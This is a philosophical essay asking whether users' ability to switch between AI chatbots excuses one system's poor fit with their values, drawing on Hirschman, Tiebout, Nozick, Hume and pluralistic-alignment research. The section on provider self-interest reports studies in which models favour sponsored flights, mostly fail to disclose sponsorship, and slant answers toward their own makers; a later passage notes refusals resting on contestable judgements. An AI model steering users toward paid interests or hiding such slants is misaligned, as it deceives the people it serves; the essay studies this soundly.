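# Exit, Competition and Plural AI Systems as Grounds for Tolerating Misalignment in a Single System

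## The argument from being able to switch, and the ideas it uses

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the aims and values that people want them to act on, but this definition doesn't specify which people. A system is misaligned with a person when it acts on aims or values that differ from that person's in ways that matter to them. Users of the same chatbot disagree about abortion, immigration, raising children and end-of-life choices, so a system can be aligned with one user and misaligned with another. According to *Measuring Relative AI Alignment in Terms of Data Pipelines*, any system has "a variety of alignment scores", and anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give each group.

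Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Nine in ten of its users believe that a competent adult may choose an assisted death, and the chatbot's advice is based on the same belief. The other tenth disagree. One of them, A, is a Catholic whose dying father has asked for help to end his life. The chatbot gives A accurate information about the law and the medicine, then offers ways to come to terms with the father's decision. Most users would call that good advice, but A wanted advice based on the Church's teaching.

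A common reply is that A can use something else. Here something else exists. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, describes Magisterium AI, a chatbot trained on papal encyclicals and Church doctrine, and Rebbe.io, a Jewish assistant that draws only on rabbinic sources. If A can open Magisterium AI in the next browser tab, the provider of the general chatbot (the organisation that trains or offers it) seems to owe A rather little. Written out, the reasoning is:

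1. The system A now uses fits A badly.
2. Another system, which fits A well enough, is available.
3. A can tell that the other system fits better, and can move to it at small cost.
4. The system A leaves does not harm people who have left it or never used it.
5. So A has no complaint that obliges the provider to change that system.

If the argument works, it shows only that A has no claim on the provider. A can still dislike the chatbot and criticise it in public, and may even be right about assisted dying. The conclusion also needs a moral assumption beyond the four premises, that a good enough way out cancels a claim to better service. Someone could accept every factual premise and still reject that assumption.

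The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "well enough" and "small cost". According to Lehrer, the religious assistants deliberately do far less than general ones. Rebbe.io discusses dietary law in detail but will not recommend a kosher restaurant. Magisterium AI leans towards the conservative reading of doctrine even on questions that divide the Church. A can accept these limits, perhaps by keeping the general chatbot for tax returns. But a Catholic who dissents from the doctrine on one point may find that neither Magisterium AI nor the general chatbot fits.

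Each premise can fail while the others hold, so each check that a case must pass tests one premise. Stating precisely what the misalignment is and who bears it tests premise 1. Testing premise 2 means asking whether a better-fitting system exists, whether it really differs from the one it would replace, and how concentrated the market is. Premise 3 depends on what users can recognise, how difficult or expensive switching would be, and whether they can still do without the system. Premise 4 depends on the effects on other people. The argument also assumes that A is a chooser, a person who picks the system they use. It does not apply unchanged to people whose employer or school picked the system, people about whom a system makes decisions, or bystanders.

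### Exit and voice

The usual terms for A's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished two ways that customers and members respond when a firm or an organisation serves them badly. Exit is leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Voice is trying to change the organisation, by complaint, petition, vote or protest. Applied to AI, exit means leaving a system for another one, or for none, and voice means trying to change a system while still subject to it.

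Exit is easy for A, who doesn't have to persuade anyone or explain anything. Voice takes effort and depends on somebody at the company paying attention, but it lets A keep whatever is good about the chatbot. A provider has more reason to take a complaint seriously when the person complaining could leave. But every departure also removes a person who might have complained, so if most users who share A's view move to Magisterium AI, those who stay have fewer allies.

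According to the switching argument, exit substitutes for voice, so the provider need not act on what A says if A can leave. Hirschman's scheme does not establish this, because it describes how organisations learn that something is wrong and come under pressure to fix it, not what they owe the people they serve.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applied the ideas of exit and voice to AI early on. It suggests asking, about any system, whether the people it affects can withdraw from it completely and whether they could use competing products. It argues that the need for voice grows as the public comes to depend on a few platforms and leaving gets harder.

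A protest by ChatGPT users shows how the two questions can have different answers. When OpenAI decided to retire its GPT-4o model, many people who had grown attached to it campaigned under the tag #Keep4o to get it back. Rival chatbots were easily available, but *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, found that exit was closed to these users for two reasons. ChatGPT was central to their work and study, and they saw their companion as existing only on that platform, so moving it to another provider made no sense to them. They turned to collective pressure instead. Premise 2 was false for these users, even though a list of competing products would have suggested it was true.

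### Many views inside one model

Letting people switch between AI systems is one way to serve people whose values differ. Research on pluralistic alignment has mostly focused instead on making a single model serve them all.

The standard training method shows why that is hard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and train the chatbot to score well on it. A single reward model for everybody averages over their disagreements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses PRISM, a dataset of what people want from chatbots, concludes that this averaging spreads the benefits unfairly across users and risks erasing minority views. Even among the many people who wanted truthfulness, there were different ideas of what makes something true.

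*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, defines three kinds of pluralism that a model might have. A hypothetical question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) helps to tell them apart. The question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets when 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

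- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The set of reasonable answers to a question *x* is its Overton window, *W(x)*, and the model's output should equal *W(x)*. On car-free streets, the reply sets out all three positions.
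- **Steerable pluralism.** Given a question *x* and an attribute *a* (a value, a school of thought, a group of people), the model produces an answer that faithfully reflects *a*. A user who asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first gets an answer that does so.
- **Distributional pluralism.** For a question *x*, the model is as likely to give an answer *y* as the reference population is: *P*(model gives *y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(person gives *y* | *x*). Over a hundred runs of the question, it recommends broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions about 30 times and current access about 20 times.

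Sorensen and colleagues present all three as ways in which "a single model or system can be pluralistic". Distributional pluralism, for example, concerns the spread of one model's answers. In the switching argument, values vary across systems, and each system may hold one view as long as people can reach a system that suits them.

The difference is large for a minority. If 10% of the population shares A's view, a distributionally pluralistic model gives A's answer 10% of the time and the majority's answer 90% of the time. A separate system that suits A can give A's answer every time. The table extends this calculation to all users, assuming they ask equally often and want an answer that starts from their own view.

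| Arrangement | Fitting answers for the 90% | Fitting answers for the 10% who share A's view | Fitting answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| One distributionally pluralistic model | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Two systems, with each user on the one that suits them | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 82% is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. So drawing answers in proportion to opinion helps A a little but gives a worse average fit than a model that leaves out A's group altogether. The fit drops further when opinion is more divided. With the 50/30/20 split on car-free streets, a user would get an answer from their own camp only 38% of the time.

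Sorensen and colleagues recommend the definition for other uses, such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, so this is not a defect in it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that calibrating a model to a population does not guarantee a suitable answer for any particular user, or even that the model represents each group's views correctly. In their example, two groups of equal size favour an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still matches the population's overall 50/50 split.

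The other two kinds come closer to what A wants. An Overton pluralistic reply would always include A's view, alongside the one A rejects. A steerable model could do better, because A would set it to Catholic teaching once and get fitting answers from then on. If that works, premise 1 is false and the switching argument is unnecessary. But A has not exited, because the provider still decides which settings to permit and could later remove A's. Sorensen and colleagues accept that somebody has to set such limits, since few people would want a setting for hate speech.

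Work on the distributional kind has moved on quickly since 2024. That year, Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training mostly moved models' answers further from human opinion. For one 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the distance between its answers and those of people in the United States rose from 0.37 before the training to 0.53 after it, where zero means identical distributions.

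Two papers from autumn 2026 report progress in the other direction. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a country's spread of opinion without learning from any survey answers. Their method picks out the demographic traits that matter for a question, builds groups from public statistics, generates several viewpoints within each group, and averages their predicted answers. Across 28,763 country-question pairs and a health-focused subset, the estimates came 8.4% to 26.4% closer to real opinion than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that gives each broad community a single viewpoint. Oddly, counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by estimated size.

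Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model directly on American survey results. The mean distance from human answers, on a different scale from the one above, was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained one on questions it had not seen. As a side effect, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively, and Jo calls the effects of such training on other tasks unpredictable and unstable.

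These gains are useful to anyone who wants to use a model in place of an opinion poll, but they help A very little. Even if Jo had reduced the distance to zero, the model would still give A's answer 10 times in 100.

### Proposals for plural systems

Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, use the term "system pluralism" for "an AI landscape consisting of diverse systems". They argue against relying on one system because it can hold many perspectives only by following some theory of how to combine them, and people disagree about that theory too. They imagine a teacher who wants to use a language model in class while some parents object to its social and political values. The school can do without the model, or it can add a second one from a different provider. However, Hodel and Kotut would not accept the switching argument, because their ideal is that an AI system should affect only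 people who have explicitly approved it, even when someone else is using it. Being free to leave a system falls far short of approving it. They concede that the ideal is "practically infeasible".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closer to the argument. In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed as *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said that people need a wide choice of AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press". He thinks no AI system is unbiased. If so, every provider's system will suit some people badly, and the most anyone can offer is a choice among systems with different biases.

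LeCun's practical proposal is Project Tapestry, run by the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that he advises. Partners around the world would train a shared base model together, each keeping its own data, and then adapt the model to their own languages, laws and values. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes the intended result as many national, cultural and industry models, not "one model to rule them all". About 30 people met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project, and the organisers expect the first adapted models in 2027, so A cannot switch to one yet.

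LeCun told the UN audience that "people will just use the best system that's around," and the AI Alliance's workshop report predicts that users will not adopt local models in large numbers if these are much less capable than the leading ones. Both remarks bear on premise 2, because a system can match A's values exactly and still not fit well enough if it is worse at everything else.

Others propose diversity for the sake of safety. Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, calls for policies that secure "the greatest possible diversity of AI models". Lehrer argues that if all systems share the same assumptions, billions of them could share one design flaw, and that the remedy is "to make them disagree". King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports a similar idea from a team that includes the computer scientist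 Hector Zenil. The team argues that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment of a sufficiently powerful system, and proposes an ecosystem of AI agents with different values that check one another, with none allowed to dominate. If this works, the protection comes from how the systems affect each other, and A would have it without ever switching. This is a reason to want several systems, but it does not show that a provider may leave A badly served.

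*A Silver Bullet For Sane AI*, a partisan essay written against what its author sees as left-wing bias in chatbots, proposes the most direct way to give users a second option. Developers first build a model's abilities, at great expense, and then fine-tune its style and opinions cheaply. The essay would require any company that releases the fine-tuned version to release the earlier one as well, so that users could have a model "aligned with the user". It admits that the boundary between the two stages would be difficult to write into law. Even if that were solved, a model with less fine-tuning would not necessarily fit A. For example, a Catholic who wants a model that reflects Church teaching gets no closer to one when the company's fine-tuning is removed.

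*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest defence of plurality. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, but they write in a personal capacity. They reject the assumption that ideal reasoners would eventually agree on one ethics, and picture society as a patchwork quilt of communities with lasting differences. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they ask an older question, "How can we live together?" Their answer includes letting communities customise the systems they use and dividing authority over AI among many centres. They do not expect separation to be enough, because communities' norms also affect outsiders, as when a social media platform applies one set of rules to billions of users. Courts, legislatures and negotiation have to deal with the resulting friction, so their proposal needs what Hirschman calls voice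 as well as exit.

Economic theorists have begun to ask whether a market would produce useful plurality without anyone designing it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models many providers and users with different objectives, and derives a condition under which every user does as well as they would with a fully aligned model, even though no provider shares their aims. It builds on *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which shows that rival providers can together serve a single user well even when none fits alone, provided that their biases surround the user's position. On this theory, premise 2 may be stronger than necessary, because A might be served well by a suitable set of systems even if none of them fits A individually.

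## Naming the misalignment and the person who bears it

Premise 1 of the switching argument, that the system fits A badly, is too vague to judge. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The kind of misfit also matters, because people use "misalignment" for at least four different things. One is a refusal that is right, which needs no excuse. For the other three, the option to switch can often excuse a difference in reasonable values and sometimes a provider's self-interest, but not a defect that nobody wants.

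### Four complaints with one name

A's complaint about assisted dying comes from a difference in reasonable values. The chatbot works as its provider intended, most users like its answers, and a thoughtful person can hold A's view. Rewriting the default answer to suit A would make it suit most other users less well. Sending A to Magisterium AI may therefore be better for everybody, and the switching argument is most plausible in this case.

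Now suppose the chatbot also recommends a funeral plan to A because the seller pays the provider, which is a case of provider self-interest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested such conflicts by having models act as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. When the choice was between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%, so a traveller could gain a lot by changing models. But the traveller would need to know that the model was favouring sponsors, and in a test of disclosure Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

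In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more favourably than they treated other companies, but the study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The estimate for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about xAI and wholly unfavourable ones about every other company. Finke and Casper describe such behaviour as "undetectable through normal interactions" and leave open whether the companies intended it. A user who knew about the slant could ask one company's model about another company, but few users would think to do so based on their own conversations alone.

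Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes the stronger objection that a developer owes loyalty, much as a trustee does, to users who come to rely on its assistant over months. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that conflict. Lange argues that a developer likewise wrongs users if it tunes an assistant to keep them engaged at the expense of their interests, whether or not any harm follows. Lange adds that leaving does not protect users from harms caused by choices the developer made for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

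This seems right for a companion app whose users cannot see what it was tuned for. It seems too strict for a free chatbot with clearly labelled advertisements, if an equally good one without them costs little. Users of that chatbot know the terms and can refuse them, so the developer's self-interest starts to look like part of what they accept in exchange for free use. Lange would probably disagree where users have come to rely on the assistant, because the duty of loyalty requires a developer to eliminate or neutralise a conflict of interest, and to stop the activity if it can do neither.

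A defect is different again. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that plans correctly to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes them. It classes this as misalignment, along with behaviour that offends society's values, although nobody disputes that crushing the crisps is a mistake. If A's chatbot misstates the law on assisted dying, the provider cannot defend the error by saying that it suits nine users in ten. A can limit the damage by leaving, but the next user will meet the same error. The one borderline case is a provider that openly sells a less reliable model at a lower price. Its users have traded quality for price, so the switching argument regains some force.

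Finally, suppose A's brother asks the chatbot to help him forge their father's signature on a consent form, and it refuses. The system is misaligned with the brother, but he has no legitimate complaint. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, with everyone the system affects. A chatbot that forged the signature would be directly aligned but not socially aligned. If the brother can easily switch to a system that will do it, the outcome is worse, because the refusal no longer protects the father.

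Not every refusal is right. The same chatbot might refuse to help A write a letter asking the father to reconsider, saying that the letter would put pressure on a dying man. That refusal rests on a contestable value judgement, and A could reasonably look for help elsewhere. Providers have an interest in presenting refusals that avoid controversy as refusals that prevent harm, because preventing harm sounds better.

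### When a system favours one party too much

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to sort these cases. It treats alignment as a relation between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. The last column of the table adds what would change if one user left.

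| Who gains unduly | Who loses | Example | Does one user's leaving end the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals | For that user, if they notice |
| AI system | Society | Its manipulation of users spreads misinformation | Not while others use it |
| User | Society | It lets the user dominate other people | Yes for that user's share, but they have no reason to leave |
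| Developer | User | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals | For that user, if they notice |
| Developer | Society | It undermines valuable institutions | Not while others use it |
| Society | User | It limits the user's freedom too much for the sake of national security | Yes, unless every system has the same limits |
| Nobody | User | It breaks and harms the user | For that user, from then on |
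| Nobody | Society | It is unfair, or has destructive social effects | Not while others use it |

The brother's case does not appear in the table because a system that stops him from forging a signature does not favour society *unduly*. Not every cost to a developer counts as misalignment, either. Gabriel and colleagues mention strong privacy protections that users value but that leave a company without a workable business. A system with such protections could still be aligned with human values.

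A's original complaint, that the chatbot favours other users over A, is harder to classify because the scheme has no separate entry for one group of users gaining at another's expense. Gabriel and colleagues do recognise the problem elsewhere, warning that assistants may be insensitive to local values and to the needs of certain groups. The omission matters here because switching works better against this kind of misalignment than against any other.

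The scheme depends on what counts as "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues think the standard should come from principles that respect rights and that people reach through fair public deliberation. If so, a provider cannot show that it treats users fairly by pointing out that most of them stay, because they may not have noticed that the system doesn't serve them well.

### Four positions around one system

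The word "user" is also too broad for the switching argument. A is a chooser, but people can be in three other positions. An assigned user works with a system that an employer, school or office chose. A decision subject does not use the system but is the subject of its decisions or advice. A bystander is affected by other people's use of it. These positions describe a person's relation to a particular system, so one person can be a chooser at home and an assigned user at work.

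Consider a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A doctor picks the model for her ward. A nurse has to use it, which means responding to every alert. A patient receives treatment based on it, and the other customers of the patient's insurer help to pay for the tests. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis and that the doctor can choose between two models, with these invented figures:

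| | Cautious model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, out of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| False alarms | 150 | 40 |
| Total alerts | 169 | 56 |
| Cost of follow-up tests, at €200 per alert | €33,800 | €11,200 |

The doctor picks the cautious model because she most fears missing a case, so it is well aligned for her. The nurse has 113 more alerts to answer while other patients wait. Three patients with sepsis get treatment that would otherwise have come too late, and 110 patients without it go through needless tests. If the insurer has 50,000 other customers and passes on the whole difference in cost, each of them pays about 45 cents more.

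Reasonable people could prefer either model, so this starts as a difference in values. But if the company behind the cautious model also sells the follow-up test, the caution may serve the company's own interest. If the software drops alerts whenever the ward's network restarts, it is defective. If a manager tells it to hide alerts before an inspection, it should refuse. Several of the people involved could make each of these complaints, and the answer to one person may not satisfy another.

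Only the doctor can simply switch models. The nurse would have to change jobs. A patient with sepsis is too ill to compare hospitals and may not know that a model was involved. The insurer's customers could move to another insurer, but it might cover the same hospital. The doctor's ability to switch is no substitute for theirs, because her choice applies to all of them. Moving to the strict model would spare the nurse 113 alerts and save the customers 45 cents each, but it would delay three patients' diagnoses.

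Existing terms tend to divide people differently. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. End users count as shareholders, which puts the nurse in the same group as the company that sells the model. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where the people affected are not shareholders. This fits the patient but leaves out users who had no say.

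Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, define a "non-user" as someone who does not operate an assistant but becomes involved through information about them, through sensing in a shared space, or through what the assistant says or does. Their review of 58 studies describes assistants that draw sensitive conclusions about people who never used them, or that mistake a third party's speech for the user's. These cases show that even a personal assistant, which looks like the purest case of individual choice, can have decision subjects and bystanders. The review does not show how common such cases are, because it excluded studies without an identifiable risk.

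### A rival test

The switching argument concerns whether a badly served person can go elsewhere. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) starts instead from the harm that a system might still do after its makers have taken precautions. It discusses autonomous robots that go on learning after people start to use them. The paper argues that full alignment is impossible, partly because values conflict and change, and partly because nobody can encode them completely, so designers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

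The paper compares this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep the heights low and the ground soft. What is left is residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that this risk is judged acceptable, but it does not fully settle what "acceptable" means. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions:

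1. **The risk is limited.** Likelihood and severity count, and so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and whether small risks add up.
2. **The risk is justified.** Somebody can publicly defend the decision to tolerate it, taking into account who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
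3. **The assessment is open to revision.** Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children in a hotter climate, so a judgement of safety has to change when conditions do.

The test also has limits. Van Lier and colleagues leave open what would change for systems based on language models. The test concerns risks of harm, so it barely applies to A's complaint that the advice starts from the wrong values. It could also miss the wrong that Lange describes, where a conflicted developer does no damage. But unlike the switching argument, it covers everyone a system puts at risk, whether or not they chose the system.

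An available alternative can help with the first condition. If the chatbot serves A badly today and A can use another tomorrow, the bad effects are brief and mostly reversible. The same is true of the ward if the hospital can replace a faulty model within a day. But an alternative does not undo harm already done, and a patient whose sepsis the model missed may not recover.

Alternatives also make revision easier. With a second model, the hospital has a comparison for the first and a fallback if it has to turn the first off. Without a fallback, staff might keep using a model they no longer trust. Somebody still needs the authority and the duty to reassess the first model. If dissatisfied doctors simply switch to another product, the official assessment of the first may not change.

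Alternatives help least with justification. Van Lier and colleagues warn that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or "realistic alternatives", and that such acceptance does not make its risks ethically acceptable. A realistic alternative removes only one of these doubts about a chooser's consent. The chooser may still lack information, as the undisclosed sponsorships show. The number of models on the market does not justify the risk to the nurse and the patient, because neither had the power to accept or decline it. The hospital would have to justify the cautious model to them on other grounds, such as the three sepsis cases it catches that the strict model misses.

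## Why a way out might excuse a poor fit, and when it does not

The switching argument assumes that a good enough way out cancels A's claim to better service. Philosophers and economists have long defended similar assumptions about states, towns, religious communities and employers by appealing to consent, welfare, liberty or freedom from domination. Each ground requires something different of the exit, so a case can satisfy one ground but not another.

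### Consent

A knows roughly how the chatbot answers questions about dying, could easily leave, and keeps using it. On the consent view, A agrees to those answers by staying, and a provider does not wrong people by giving them what they agreed to.

John Locke reasoned this way about government in the seventeenth century. Few people promise to obey the state they live in, so Locke argued that they consent tacitly by enjoying what it provides, even if they only travel on its roads.

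Hume gave the classic reply in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He thought consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but a very rare one. He argued that staying in a country implies consent only if people believe they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not free to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's rule by remaining aboard.

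The passenger did not choose to board, and he cannot get off. Easy exit solves only the second problem. Suppose he wakes in harbour, with the gangway down, and learns where the ship is going. If he then stays for the voyage, it seems fair to say that he has agreed to it from that point on, but he never agreed to anything that happened while he slept. People whose phones acquire an AI assistant through an automatic update are in a similar position. So are the travellers whose booking assistant favours sponsors without telling them, except that they do not yet know what they would be agreeing to by staying.

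Hume thought the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A would be in that position if A read a clear account of how the chatbot handles moral questions before signing up. This seems to me the best case for the consent ground, and it depends at least as much on what A knew at the start as on how easily A can leave.

A person who stays with a chatbot has not necessarily agreed to everything it does. A may put up with the advice about dying because the chatbot is excellent at tax returns. Staying shows only that A prefers the whole package to the alternatives, given the difficulty of switching. Similarly, someone who knowingly buys a car with an ugly dashboard can't complain about the dashboard, but can complain if the brakes fail. If A leaves, the consent ground no longer applies, because leaving is a refusal.

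### Welfare

The welfare ground is that people end up better off when they can choose the option that suits them, and it does not depend on anyone's consent.

The standard version of this argument comes from Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), in which he asked how governments could find out which public services people want. Asking people does not work well, because anyone whose answer affects their tax bill has a reason to understate how much they value a park. Tiebout's solution was to let towns offer different combinations of services and taxes, and to let people move. Parents choose a town that spends heavily on schools, and golfers choose one with a municipal course, so their moves reveal which services they want. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person can get to what they want.

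For chatbots, this means nobody has to settle which view of assisted dying a system should start from. Several providers try different answers, users choose among them, and more people get advice they can use.

The result depends on seven assumptions, which Tiebout states openly:

1. People can move freely, and their preferences are fixed.
2. They know how the towns differ.
3. There are many towns.
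4. Jobs do not tie anyone to a place. (Tiebout imagines everybody living on dividends.)
5. One town's services do not help or harm another town.
6. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident.
7. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose them.

Tiebout conceded that real people are neither fully informed nor fully mobile, though the few studies available in 1956 suggested they had "a surprising awareness" of how towns differed.

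Free movement matters because people show what they want by moving. In Tiebout's example, lifeguards win higher wages and taxes rise in every town with a beach. Residents who never swim would like to leave, but each has to ask whether the tax saving is worth the cost of moving. A faces the same kind of decision. If the poor fit costs A *m* each month, A expects to use such a system for *T* months, and moving costs *c* once, then moving to an equally good system that fits pays only if *mT* > *c*. Suppose *m* is €4, *T* is 12 and *c* is €60. Staying costs A €48 and moving costs €60, so A stays and looks to the provider like a satisfied customer. A provider can therefore serve a user badly without losing that user, as long as the poor fit costs the user no more than moving would.

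The assumption of full information has a better defence. According to *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, markets do not need every buyer to be informed, because a minority who shop around put pressure on suppliers, and everyone benefits. This is convincing where informed and uninformed people want the same thing, such as fewer errors, but much less so where their values differ. If most of the users who compare chatbots favour assisted dying, competing for them gives providers no reason to serve A's group.

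The assumption about size fits AI worst. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach and has 600, so it can't double its population, and the others have to live elsewhere. This limit keeps the number of towns high. A chatbot provider that buys more computing power can add a million users without crowding out existing users, so one of the forces behind the variety of Tiebout's towns is much weaker for AI.

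### Liberty

Defenders of the liberty ground care less about how well people end up than about who may decide for whom. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a fantasy in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. If someone creates a world in order to rule it as absolute monarch, everyone else soon leaves. The worlds that last are those whose inhabitants cannot imagine another lasting world they would prefer.

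The nearest real equivalent is a "framework" in which people are free to found, join and leave many kinds of community. Nozick lists, among others, Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and doubts that one kind of life would be best for all of them. So no one should impose a single kind of community on everybody. But each community may be strict with its own members. A kibbutz can require equal sharing and refuse to exempt a member who wants to stay. By the same reasoning, a provider may build a chatbot around a contested view of dying, and A has no right to a version that makes an exception for Catholics.

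*The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) likewise makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) summarises the book as holding that minority groups should get no special rights, but that they may run themselves illiberally because members who dislike it can leave.

Nozick considers a case in which nearly everyone wants to live in communist communities, so that no other kind can survive. He says that the one dissenter then has to conform, and that the others do not violate his rights. If he is right, the provider needs no excuse, whether or not Magisterium AI exists. Anyone who thinks its existence matters must be relying partly on a ground other than Nozick's.

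Nozick also sees that real communities fall short of the fantasy. Finding out about other communities takes effort, moving costs money, and some communities keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. In the fantasy, a creator could imagine people who most want to live as slaves in that creator's world and so would never leave, even though they were free to go. Nozick therefore adds a rule that creators may not knowingly design people to want to stay.

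Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, objects to a 1992 paper in which Kukathas judged a culture by whether its members were "prepared to acquiesce in it". She argues that people may acquiesce because they lack power or have been taught since birth that they are inferior. Her example is Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel, where boys learned almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. A boy who would rather have been a farmer or a musician was free to leave but ill prepared for any other life. Kukathas also held that the state should annul a forced marriage if someone appeals to it, but Okin points out that a family has many ways to stop a daughter from appealing.

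Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, conclude that people need the capabilities that make leaving possible as well as a right not to be stopped from leaving. Okin went on to write about "realistic" rights of exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002).

Kukathas replies with the example, recounted by Norton, of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little of the world beyond his village and has never questioned his beliefs. The fisherman is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill, and finds meaning in his religion. He may even have an interest in avoiding challenges to his outlook. The example shows that a person can live well without weighing alternatives. But it does not show that the fisherman could leave if his life went badly, which an excuse based on exit requires. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) does accept that the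 scope of the right to exit depends on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to leave.

Okin's objection has little force in the case of an adult like A, who has tried other chatbots and can compare them. It has more force in the case of a child whose only tutor since the age of six has been one system, or a lonely person who has come to depend on a companion app. Nozick himself thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist.

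He also thought that telling people not to join is a stronger reply than telling them to leave. People who have settled in a community find it hard to go when it changes, much as the #Keep4o users did when OpenAI withdrew the model they were attached to. Nozick's remedy is a contract, made when people join, that promises compensation if the community departs from agreed terms. Members could use the money to leave. A provider could offer something similar, such as a refund and help with moving data after a major change, but an ordinary user is in no position to negotiate this.

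### Freedom from domination

Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) defines domination as living under someone's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A's provider could likewise change the chatbot's answers overnight without asking A. But if A can easily leave and the provider wants A's money, the provider has a reason to be careful, even if A never leaves.

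Mark Warren's *Voting with Your Feet* (2011) makes a democratic case for this kind of protection, arguing that the ability to leave can be an easy and effective source of power, particularly for people without a voice. Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) urges republicans to make more use of markets and mobility. Taylor would have local governments compete for residents and would give poorer residents the money and information they need to choose. Somin's *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2012) adds that a person's decision to move is likely to change which government they live under, while their vote hardly ever changes the result of an election.

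This argument has some historical support. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Voting With Your Feet* describes the African Americans who left the South for the North in the 1940s and 1950s as poor people who voted with their feet, although federal policies that limited the acreage farmed in the South complicate the example. Most had no effective vote in the states they left. Their migration also partly answers Hume, because it shows that poverty does not always make leaving impossible.

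Republican critics doubt that markets limit power enough. In Econlib's *exit and voice 2* (2012), the economist Arnold Kling quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that democracy at work is justified for the same reason as democracy anywhere, which is that it secures people's independence better than authoritarian rule does. Kling disagrees. He likes economic relations because exit governs them, and says that anyone who dislikes how Wal-Mart treats its staff can work for Costco. If someone works for Wal-Mart because they have no other choice, he considers that the worker's problem, not Wal-Mart's.

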